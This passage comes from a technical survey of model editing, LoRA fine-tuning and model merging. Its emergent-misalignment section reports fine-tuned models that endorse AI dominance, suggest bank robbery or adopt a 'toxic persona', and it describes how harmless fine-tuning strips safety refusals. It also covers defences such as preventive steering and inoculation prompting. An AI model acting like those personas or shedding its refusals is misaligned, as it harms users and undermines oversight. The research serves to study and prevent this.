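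To fix this, they multiply W by an orthogonal matrix Q instead of adding an update to it. Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so QW has the same size and condition number as W. Across three models, they report a 12.08% improvement in editing over earlier methods, with 95.73% of general ability retained. Preserving size and condition number can't fully explain this result, because a random rotation would also preserve both but scramble the layer's outputs. Their method also chooses Q to keep the outputs for old keys close to what they were, which may explain much of the result.

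### The loss of mathematics and code

AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2024) is now the usual baseline for long sequences of edits. MEMIT penalizes changes to the outputs for old keys, whereas AlphaEdit prevents them. It replaces the update Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection matrix that removes every direction the old keys use. Since PK = 0, (W + ΔP)K = WK, and the outputs for old keys do not change. If all the old keys in the two-dimensional example lay along (1, 0), the projection would set the first column of every update to zero and keep the second.

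The guarantee covers only the keys in K, which come from a sample of about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested AlphaEdit with 3,000 CounterFact edits. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, 80.3% of the edits succeeded, but the average score on five general tests, including mathematics and translation, fell from 62.1 to 25.5. On Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, no edits succeeded and the average score fell from 54.8 to 17.5.

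Editing damages mathematical and programming ability most. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sequential MEMIT edits reduced mathematical problem-solving to zero, and other work in which editing lowered the rate of syntactically valid code by up to 86 percentage points in models specialised for programming. Its own experiments suggest that this happens because editing methods normally estimate the matrix C from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so directions that matter for those subjects get little protection.

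To test this, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, whose training data is public. When they estimated C from the usual Wikipedia sample, the edited model solved 35.2% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and 14.0% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. Estimating C from the model's own pretraining mixture raised these scores to 48.5% and 23.8%.

A different Wikipedia sample, taken from the developers' own collection, complicates the explanation. It raised the programming score to 23.2%, almost as much as the full mixture did, but raised mathematics only to 37.8%. A lack of code in the sample can't explain the programming gain, though the explanation is stronger for mathematics.

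Training data for most models is secret, so Kwon and colleagues generated the sample with the model itself, starting each text from one random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batch mode, Qwen3 8B solved 79.9% of GSM8K problems when the edits used this sample and 10.9% when they used Wikipedia text. Generating the sample takes about two hours per model.

Their six general benchmarks don't include refusal, so they didn't measure whether editing weakens it. If they are right that a Wikipedia sample misses what models acquire after pretraining, refusal should be at risk for the same reason as mathematics, since encyclopaedia articles contain no harmful requests for a model to decline.

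### Singular directions

Zhang and colleagues look for the damage in the weight matrix itself, without reference to any sample of text. Their account rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular directions, and the σᵢ are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 4 and 1, and its dominant direction is (1, 0). Zhang and colleagues call the sum of the singular values the energy, so this direction holds 80% of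 the energy.

They argue in three steps that damage to dominant directions causes the collapse:

- They rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from the strongest parts alone, up to 5% of the energy, and the model kept about 62.6% of its performance on GLUE tasks. Guessing can earn some of that score, because the tasks offer only a few possible answers.
- They added random disturbances of equal size along different groups of directions. Disturbing the top 20% by energy hurt the model badly, while disturbing the bottom 30% had little effect.
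- They followed the directions through the 2,000 MEMIT edits. The dominant ones gradually turned away from their original positions and were almost at right angles to them by the end.

The timing fits this account only loosely. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the dominant part's overall similarity to the original dropped sharply only after about round 15. The account may still be right, because individual directions had started to turn earlier, but this evidence alone doesn't show which change came first.

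The repair they propose, REVIVE, can be applied to the update from any editing method. It expresses the update in terms of the singular directions of W and removes every part that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. In their main experiments, the dominant directions are those that hold the top 10% of the energy. For the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), protecting the direction (1, 0) leaves only the bottom-right entry of an update.

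AlphaEdit and REVIVE both filter updates. AlphaEdit protects the directions that a sample of stored facts uses, while REVIVE protects the directions that the matrix amplifies most, regardless of which facts use them. REVIVE can be added to AlphaEdit. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits.

| Method | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | CounterFact neighbours (%) | zsRE success (%) |
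|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

AlphaEdit alone did well on zsRE but hardly better than chance on CounterFact. Its GLUE scores collapsed completely after 8,000 edits, while MEMIT's had collapsed by 3,000. Methods with REVIVE kept an average of 86.3% of their original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. On GPT-J, REVIVE's advantage over AlphaEdit was smaller, with 93.9% of paraphrases correct against AlphaEdit's 86.8%.

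At 20,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT with REVIVE succeeded on 91.9% of edits and AlphaEdit with REVIVE on 97.5%. Scores for neighbouring facts fell from 89.7% before editing to 56.9% and 57.7% respectively. REVIVE therefore keeps the model working but protects facts close to the edited ones much less well. Protecting more of the energy preserves more of these facts but weakens the edits. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 10% to 30% for MEMIT on Llama 3, the neighbour score after 10,000 edits rose from 62.2% to 71.9%, and the paraphrase score fell from 84.6% to 67.6%.

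REVIVE's success is the best evidence for the spectral account, but the cause is still uncertain. The filter also stopped the growth in matrix size on GPT-J, which ended at 163 instead of 20,947, so some of the benefit may come from smaller changes overall rather than from the choice of directions. Kwon and colleagues tested their repair only with plain MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so it is also unknown whether a better sample of text or a filter on singular directions protects mathematical ability better.

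### Tests that flatter an edit

In Kwon and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 8B, scores on general-knowledge questions stayed near their original level while scores on mathematics and code collapsed. Locality questions should therefore not all resemble the edited facts.

A high locality score can also mean that an edit did nothing, so it is informative only alongside the success rate for the same run. NSE, a method that changes only selected neurons, had a neighbour score of 86.1% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, far above the other methods, but it got only 44.4% of paraphrases right. With REVIVE added, it got 92.3% of paraphrases right and its neighbour score fell to 65.7%.

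How the edits are grouped can also bias a comparison. Jeong and colleagues describe their test as 3,000 sequential edits, but their own fine-tuning method, KLOD, trains on all 3,000 facts together over several passes, while AlphaEdit applied them 100 at a time. By their measures, KLOD reached 99.7% success and 44.8% locality on Llama 3, against 80.3% and 15.8% for AlphaEdit. Some of that lead may come from training on every fact at once.

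Scoring can also inflate results. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct preceding words before each prediction. If the new answer is "Brasenose College, Oxford", a model that would have started with some other name is shown "Brasenose" and only has to continue with "College". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that this can overestimate success because the model is given part of the answer. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own main scores.

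The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied editing on models that take both images and text. In one example, an edit relabels an image of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, as Brasenose College. The edit got a near-perfect score under teacher forcing. When the model wrote freely, it correctly identified the library in its reasoning, rejected the new fact and gave the original answer.

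To catch such cases, they count an edit as a grounded success only if the answer is right and the written reasoning bases it on the new fact, as judged by another language model. They made single edits to Vision-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, and asked the question again with a different photograph of the same subject. They also checked how often the output kept the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer.

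| Method | Kept the reasoning format (%) | Grounded success, image fits the edit (%) | Grounded success, image contradicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 68.7 | 22.4 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.0 | 73.4 | 43.2 |
| WISE | 0.0 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveEdit | 53.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| IKE | 85.5 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

With most methods, a single edit destroyed the format. A model can lose the format and still reason, as the fine-tuned model did when it answered correctly, with reasoning the judge accepted, in 68.7% of the easier cases. But any software that relies on the markers to hide, display or monitor the reasoning would fail.

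Teacher-forced scores on Vision-R1 exceeded grounded success by 5.5 to 99 percentage points. On LLaVA 1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the gap was always under 23 points. Part of the difference comes from a stricter standard, under which a right answer without the required reasoning counts as a failure. In the conflict cases, rejecting the edit is also arguably the better behaviour, since the edit is false and the photograph is genuine. Huang and colleagues didn't test MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

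Their own system, also called CRANE, retrieves the new fact and places it in the prompt of a model they trained to use such facts. It reached 96.9% grounded success when the image contradicted the edit. However, the training makes the model favor a supplied fact over the image, which also helps anyone who can insert a false fact.

### Editing compared with retrieval

MedKIT tests editing methods on true facts that models need. Thede and colleagues took 283 comparisons between cancer treatments from 2025 onwards, such as whether one drug combination is better than, worse than or no different from another, and supplied them in 48 weekly batches. They compared 12 methods on five models with 4 or 8 billion weights. For each comparison, they asked the original question, a reworded version, and a version with the treatments in reverse order. They also asked for an open-ended comparison and a treatment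 recommendation that depended on the fact.

On the original question, MEMIT raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. Both caused large losses on open-ended comparisons, of up to 59 points, and also damaged the model's general abilities and its answers about other cancers. GRACE, which looks up stored edits when a query matches, raised accuracy by 46 points on the original question but only 0.5 on reworded versions.

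Direct editing may be at a disadvantage here because a comparison between two treatments doesn't fit the pattern of one subject with one value. MEMIT did better on facts from Wikidata, gaining 38 points on the original questions and 23 on paraphrases, while its score on neighbouring facts fell by only about 2 points. It still gained nothing on questions that needed several steps.

Retrieval left the models' other abilities almost unchanged, but its benefits were also small. A keyword search over the trial abstracts raised accuracy on the original question by 11 points and made little difference to the other tasks, partly because the right document was among the top three results only about 40% of the time. When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence into the prompt themselves, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, including the open-ended ones where no other method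 helped.

Retrieval can therefore correct a model's answers only if the search works, but its failures are easier to fix because they leave the model unchanged. An engineer can improve the search alone, whereas after a failed series of MEMIT edits, the engineer has to replace the damaged model with a saved copy. Larger models might also use the documents better than the small ones in this test.

### How deeply an edited model holds a fact

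A model could repeat a new fact on request and still reason as if it were false. Thede and colleagues tested for this with harder questions, on which further training did better than direct editing. Three methods that continued to train the model on the updates, two of them with low-rank adapters, gained an average of 49 points on the original question, 36 on reworded ones and 19 when the treatments were in reverse order. Changing many weights by training on varied examples seems to make a fact affect more of the model's behavior than making a calculated change to a few matrices. But these methods gained almost nothing on open-ended comparisons and recommendations, and they later lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates.

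A model may also keep the old fact alongside the new one. In tests by Davidson and colleagues on eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights, models updated by full fine-tuning accepted both answers as correct. The training sentences for a changed fact, such as a different cure for a made-up disease, never stated that the first answer was wrong, so nothing in the training pushed the models to reject it. Real updates have the same gap, since a news report that names a new minister seldom adds that earlier statements about the old one are out of date.

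After models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues also trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. A model that can no longer produce a fact may therefore still confirm it when a user suggests it.

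## Low-rank adapters and emergent misalignment

Model editing suits changes that can be stated as new facts. But a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters has only examples of good letters, so it has to train the model on them. Training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a common way to do this, and it takes relatively little compute. Such training can change the model's behavior far beyond the subject of the examples. In the best-known case of what researchers call emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also began to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics.

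### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where training can set every entry of ΔW. LoRA allows only updates that are the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA.

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor s is fixed. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged. In the original version, s = α/r, where α is a constant the user chooses. Many of the experiments below use a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA, with s = α/√r, which keeps high-rank adapters from learning too slowly.

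A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, so the adapter trains 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. At rank 1 it trains 8,192. The training algorithm keeps running averages only for these numbers, which saves a lot of memory.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA = 0 and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. If G is the gradient of the error with respect to W′, the chain rule gives a gradient of sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. Because B is zero at the first step, the gradient for A is also zero, and A starts to change only after B has. After training, the user can add sBA to W permanently, which leaves the model as fast as the original, or keep the adapter in a separate file and detach it later.

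The rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not how far it moves the layer's output along them. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the output for an input x changes by s(a·x)b. ROME's update has the same form. Suppose s(a·x) is about 5 for most inputs, b has length 1 and the layer's normal output has length 10. The adapter then shifts most outputs by about half their length, always in the same direction. BA is also a full 4,096 by 4,096 table that usually changes every entry of W, so the 0.4% figure doesn't measure how much of W changes. If adding b makes the rest of the model answer like a villain, the 8,192 numbers in a and b are enough to change the model's character.

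### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, before anyone had described emergent misalignment, Qi and colleagues found that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after training on harmless examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work as showing that ordinary instruction data could weaken refusal, as could a handful of demonstrations of a character who always accepts instructions.

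Qi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this happens because safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing to help will probably go on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the probabilities of the opening words. Ordinary instruction data consists largely of answers that start helping at once. Training on it makes such openings more likely, and nothing in the data teaches the model to make an exception for harmful requests. People who want a model without safeguards can exploit the same weakness.

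A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. One problem can occur without the other. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave emergently misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests and saw no strong effect.

### The insecure-code experiment

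Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw but never mentioned it. The flaws included openings for SQL injection, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database, and files that anyone may read or change (Drake and Eberstadt, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Claude had written the answers for an earlier project, and Betley and colleagues filtered out any comments or variable names that referred to security.

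The main control used 6,000 secure answers to test whether training on code was enough to cause the effect. In another control, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the models were learning what the answers implied about their author, who in the original data was secretly harming a user who had asked for help.

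Betley and colleagues then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each at temperature 1, a setting that draws words in proportion to the model's probabilities. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

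By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after training on insecure code, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Betley and colleagues trained with a rank-32 adapter, gave them only 4.7% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment with 400 answers and got 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

The secure-code control is harder to interpret on small models. Kaczér and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found misaligned answers in 0.08% of cases before training, 1.34% after secure code and 4.01% after insecure code. Training on any code also made the model less coherent. Some of the rise on a small model may therefore come from training on code in general, though insecure code produced three times as many misaligned answers as secure code.

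### Replications with other data and smaller adapters

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields other than coding, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field produced more misalignment than insecure code did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to earn money. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and correct answers produced none.

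They got similar results from a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning undoing that training. They also found it when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model couldn't simply have copied a malicious style from example answers. In their written reasoning, some of these models described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

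Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would cause emergent misalignment, training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that they found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. Models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. The effect also appears in larger open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

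A smaller adapter can even cause more misalignment than a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks, with 800 test answers each:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

In the main comparison, which pooled several training runs, adapters produced misaligned answers in 3.4% of cases and full fine-tuning on the same data in 0.3%. The researchers suggest that a small adapter can't store a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general tendency towards harm that the model already has. Full fine-tuning, on this account, has room to learn the narrow skill by itself.

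The last column supports this account only weakly, because the adapters hardly learned the narrow task at any rank and the increase is uneven. Kaczér and colleagues trained their adapters at ten times the learning rate, and those adapters gave misaligned answers to about half of a held-out set of coding requests, although the two studies measured this differently. The pattern also did not appear in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning is not safe in general either, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32B model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

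### Directions that carry the effect

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations that controls emergent misalignment. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its harmful answers and subtracted the average over its harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector to a normal model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing the direction from the activations of various misaligned models, including models trained on other data, made them more aligned.

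Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, and kept the ten that most strongly changed misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Amplifying it made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the misaligned versions. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

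They conclude that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character reduces the error on the training data. The model then answers the questions about money and power as that character too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By steering single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back close to normal. They searched one million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the account of Wang and colleagues, but it doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would be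 immune to emergent misalignment.

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning weakens safety training and returns the model to an earlier, less aligned state. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations back towards their state before instruction training, and how far it moved them along a misalignment direction. Insecure and secure code both moved the activations a long way back, with adapters and with full fine-tuning. Only adapters trained on insecure code moved them along the misalignment direction, and only those adapters produced broad misalignment. Weakened safety training alone therefore doesn't explain the effect in these models, though it may still explain why models refuse less after training on harmless data.

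Models may not all share a single misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from the base and instruction-trained versions of one model and found a cosine similarity of 0.80 in the raw activations, but only 0.31 after correcting for the way activations cluster. Removing one model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so something else must have produced the rest.

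### How well the effect holds up

*An Emergent Mirage* questions whether the effect is as robust as earlier papers implied. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in two orders, bad-good-bad and good-bad-good. They used a rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters on many matrices. Bad advice caused misalignment even when the model was trained on good advice first.

Rao and colleagues have doubts about the recovery. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of bad advice then had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. According to their abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the caption to the length-matched results still describes realignment soon after the switch to good examples. The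 safer conclusion is that good examples didn't give the model lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues also looked for the sudden rotation of adapter weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour or recur in later phases. This is evidence against treating the rotation as a warning sign. It has less bearing on the persona directions, which researchers have tested by intervening on activations.

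In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but none taught the model to give risky financial advice without also making it misaligned in other areas. In most runs, the better a model fitted the bad data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The few apparent exceptions shrank as the number of test answers grew, which suggests they were noise.

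The effect also appears with a different judge, but its measured size depends on how answers are scored. Drake and Eberstadt compared their own judge model with GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two agreed on whether an answer was misaligned 97.8% of the time. They found that 6.6% of the coding model's coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all its answers. Models trained on code may also answer ordinary questions with code, which cannot count as misaligned and so could lower the measured rate. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.8%, so the code answers had not been hiding much of it.

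The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions asked. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent but harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves little. Prompts with more room produced more misaligned answers. A low rate on one set of questions is therefore not evidence of safety on another.

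Zhang and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning merely exposes what the pretrained model would have said. For each question, they compared the model's harmlessness score before instruction training with its score after narrow fine-tuning. The average correlation was about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variance. None of the 16 models showed a significant correlation of average scores on 24 versions of the original questions, but most did on larger sets. A prompt's activations before the narrow fine-tuning predicted the later scores better, explaining 20% to 50% of the variance. The pretrained model's tendencies thus shape where misalignment appears, but the fine-tuning data still matter.

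Askin and colleagues crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), and trained a separate model on bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too, but less likely to write a harmful summary. Misalignment spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The effect appeared across all these data, but unevenly, so a company that tests a fine-tuned model only on advice could misjudge how it behaves as a summariser.

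Most experiments use wrong answers written by a model, and the evidence conflicts on whether real data has the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, some full of errors, and found under 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange site and found that both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Highly rated chemistry answers don't suggest malice, so their effect looks more like the general damage from fine-tuning on harmless data that Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. Wang's and Zhang's teams also used different models and judges.

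Bad data can cause misalignment even when most of the training set is good. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared, so developers who can inspect activations may detect the problem earlier than those who only read outputs.

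### Realignment with good examples

The simplest remedy is to train the model again on good answers. Wang and colleagues did this with the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples in each, its misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%, although it had nothing to do with code. (The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

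Askin and colleagues trained each misaligned model on good examples from each of their 12 combinations. Most of these sets brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which bad data had caused it, and training on an aligned teacher's outputs also worked. Realignment thus spreads across tasks more easily than misalignment does.

Some of the old behaviour may survive realignment, however. Wang and colleagues realigned one GPT-4o model on health advice and another on secure code. The first still wrote insecure code more often than the second. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. These results and the second misalignment that Rao and colleagues induced suggest that developers should test a realigned model on the original bad task and repeat the tests after any further training.

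### Prevention during training

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may prefer to prevent misalignment from the start. Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

One of them uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To get a vector for "evil", an experimenter collects answers to the same questions under a system prompt that asks for evil behaviour and under one that asks for helpful behaviour. At a chosen layer, the vector is the difference between the average activations:

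e = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).

Here h₊ is the activations during evil answers and h₋ is the activations during helpful ones. If their averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is e = (2, 0). Subtracting a multiple of e while the model runs can make it less evil, but this leaves the changed weights in place and may not fully work. In the Llama 3.3 70B experiment, steering the damaged model with a similar vector for honesty still left between 20.8% and 24.2% of answers misaligned, down from 40.7%.

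Preventive steering instead adds the vector during training, so that each activation h becomes h + αe, and removes it afterwards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fitting the bad examples requires moving the activations one unit towards evil. If the experimenter adds that unit, the weights don't have to change to produce it. If the experimenter subtracts a unit, the weights have to produce a shift of two, and the model is worse once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar effect when they steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, with misaligned answers rising from about 24% to about 50%.

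Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a prompt. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, so the bad answers are no longer evidence of how it behaves without that instruction. This resembles the control in the original experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

A third option is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. This penalty discourages all changes, including harmless ones.

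The last option is to mix good examples from another dataset into the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by scoring each example with

(L_bad − L_good) / L_good,

where L_good is the aligned model's average error per token on the answer, and L_bad is the same error averaged over several deliberately misaligned models. (Their formula also adds a small constant to the denominator.) A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one does not. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so they removed those.

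The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad medical advice. The last column comes from a separate test in which they used reinforcement learning to teach a 3B model mathematics. The model's accuracy before training was 66.3%.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions (%) | Incoherent on general questions (%) | Bad medical advice (%) | Mathematics after reinforcement learning (%) |
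|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.2 | 1.9 | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 4.8 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| 5% random good data | 4.4 | 13.3 | 52.0 | 91.3 |
| 5% selected good data | 1.5 | 10.6 | 52.4 | not tested |

Averaged over four bad datasets, preventive steering reduced misalignment by 96.6%, and selected data reduced it by 94.3%. Kaczér and colleagues count it against a method if the model fails to learn the narrow bad task, because the method might also block legitimate training. But a provider that doesn't want its model to give bad medical advice would see preventive steering's lower score on learning the narrow task as an advantage.

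The harm to mathematics training is more serious. Preventive steering at the usual strength left the model far worse at mathematics than before training, and at a fifth of that strength the model learned nothing. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so steering it towards evil spoils them. The KL penalty did little harm in mathematics, but it stopped a model from learning algebra in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. Accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, against 30% or more with ordinary training. The penalty didn't hurt learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

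Selected data looks like the best default, on these numbers, for a provider that doesn't know what its customers will train on. It adds only 5% to the training data, although the provider first has to build some misaligned models to select it. Most of the scores come from single runs, and the advantage over random data may be smaller than it looks, since random data did almost as well on one of the four datasets. Inoculation prompting may also work better than the table suggests, because it worked well on the 32B model. Drake and Eberstadt also found that it cut misalignment from 4.75% to 0% in a model trained on insecure code, and raised the coherence of the model's code from 65% to 87%.

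## Merging fine-tuned models

A developer with one model trained for chat and another trained for mathematics may want a single model that does both. Training it directly would take both sets of data and a lot of computing power. Merging needs only the two sets of weights, which it combines by simple arithmetic.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development and notes that merged models have reached the top of public rankings such as the Open LLM Leaderboard. Free software called MergeKit can merge models on an ordinary computer without graphics processors. Large developers also merge models. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3 describes averaging models from runs with different data and settings at several stages of training after pretraining.

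### Averages, task vectors and TIES

The simplest method takes the average of each weight across the models. Task arithmetic gives the user more control. It computes a task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ for each fine-tuned model θᵢ, with θ₀ as the shared starting model, and adds these vectors back in chosen amounts:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With K models and every λ set to 1/K, this is the plain average. Larger values of λ keep more of each skill, and a negative value subtracts a behaviour. Developers can also apply a task vector to another model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) describes ParamΔ, a method that adds the task vector from instruction tuning to a newer version of the base model so that the developer doesn't have to repeat the tuning.

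Scaling a task vector up too far damages the model's abilities, so it is not a way to make the model extra safe. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the instruction-tuning vector by 1.1, the model followed 75.4% of the instructions in a standard test. At 2.0 it followed 10.3%, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems had fallen from 55.1% to 0.6%.

Task vectors often disagree about a weight. If one model needs it higher and the other needs it lower, their changes largely cancel, and the merged model may lose both skills. TIES, a method from 2023, deals with this in three steps:

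- It trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
- For each weight, it adds up the remaining increases and the remaining decreases and chooses the direction with the larger total.
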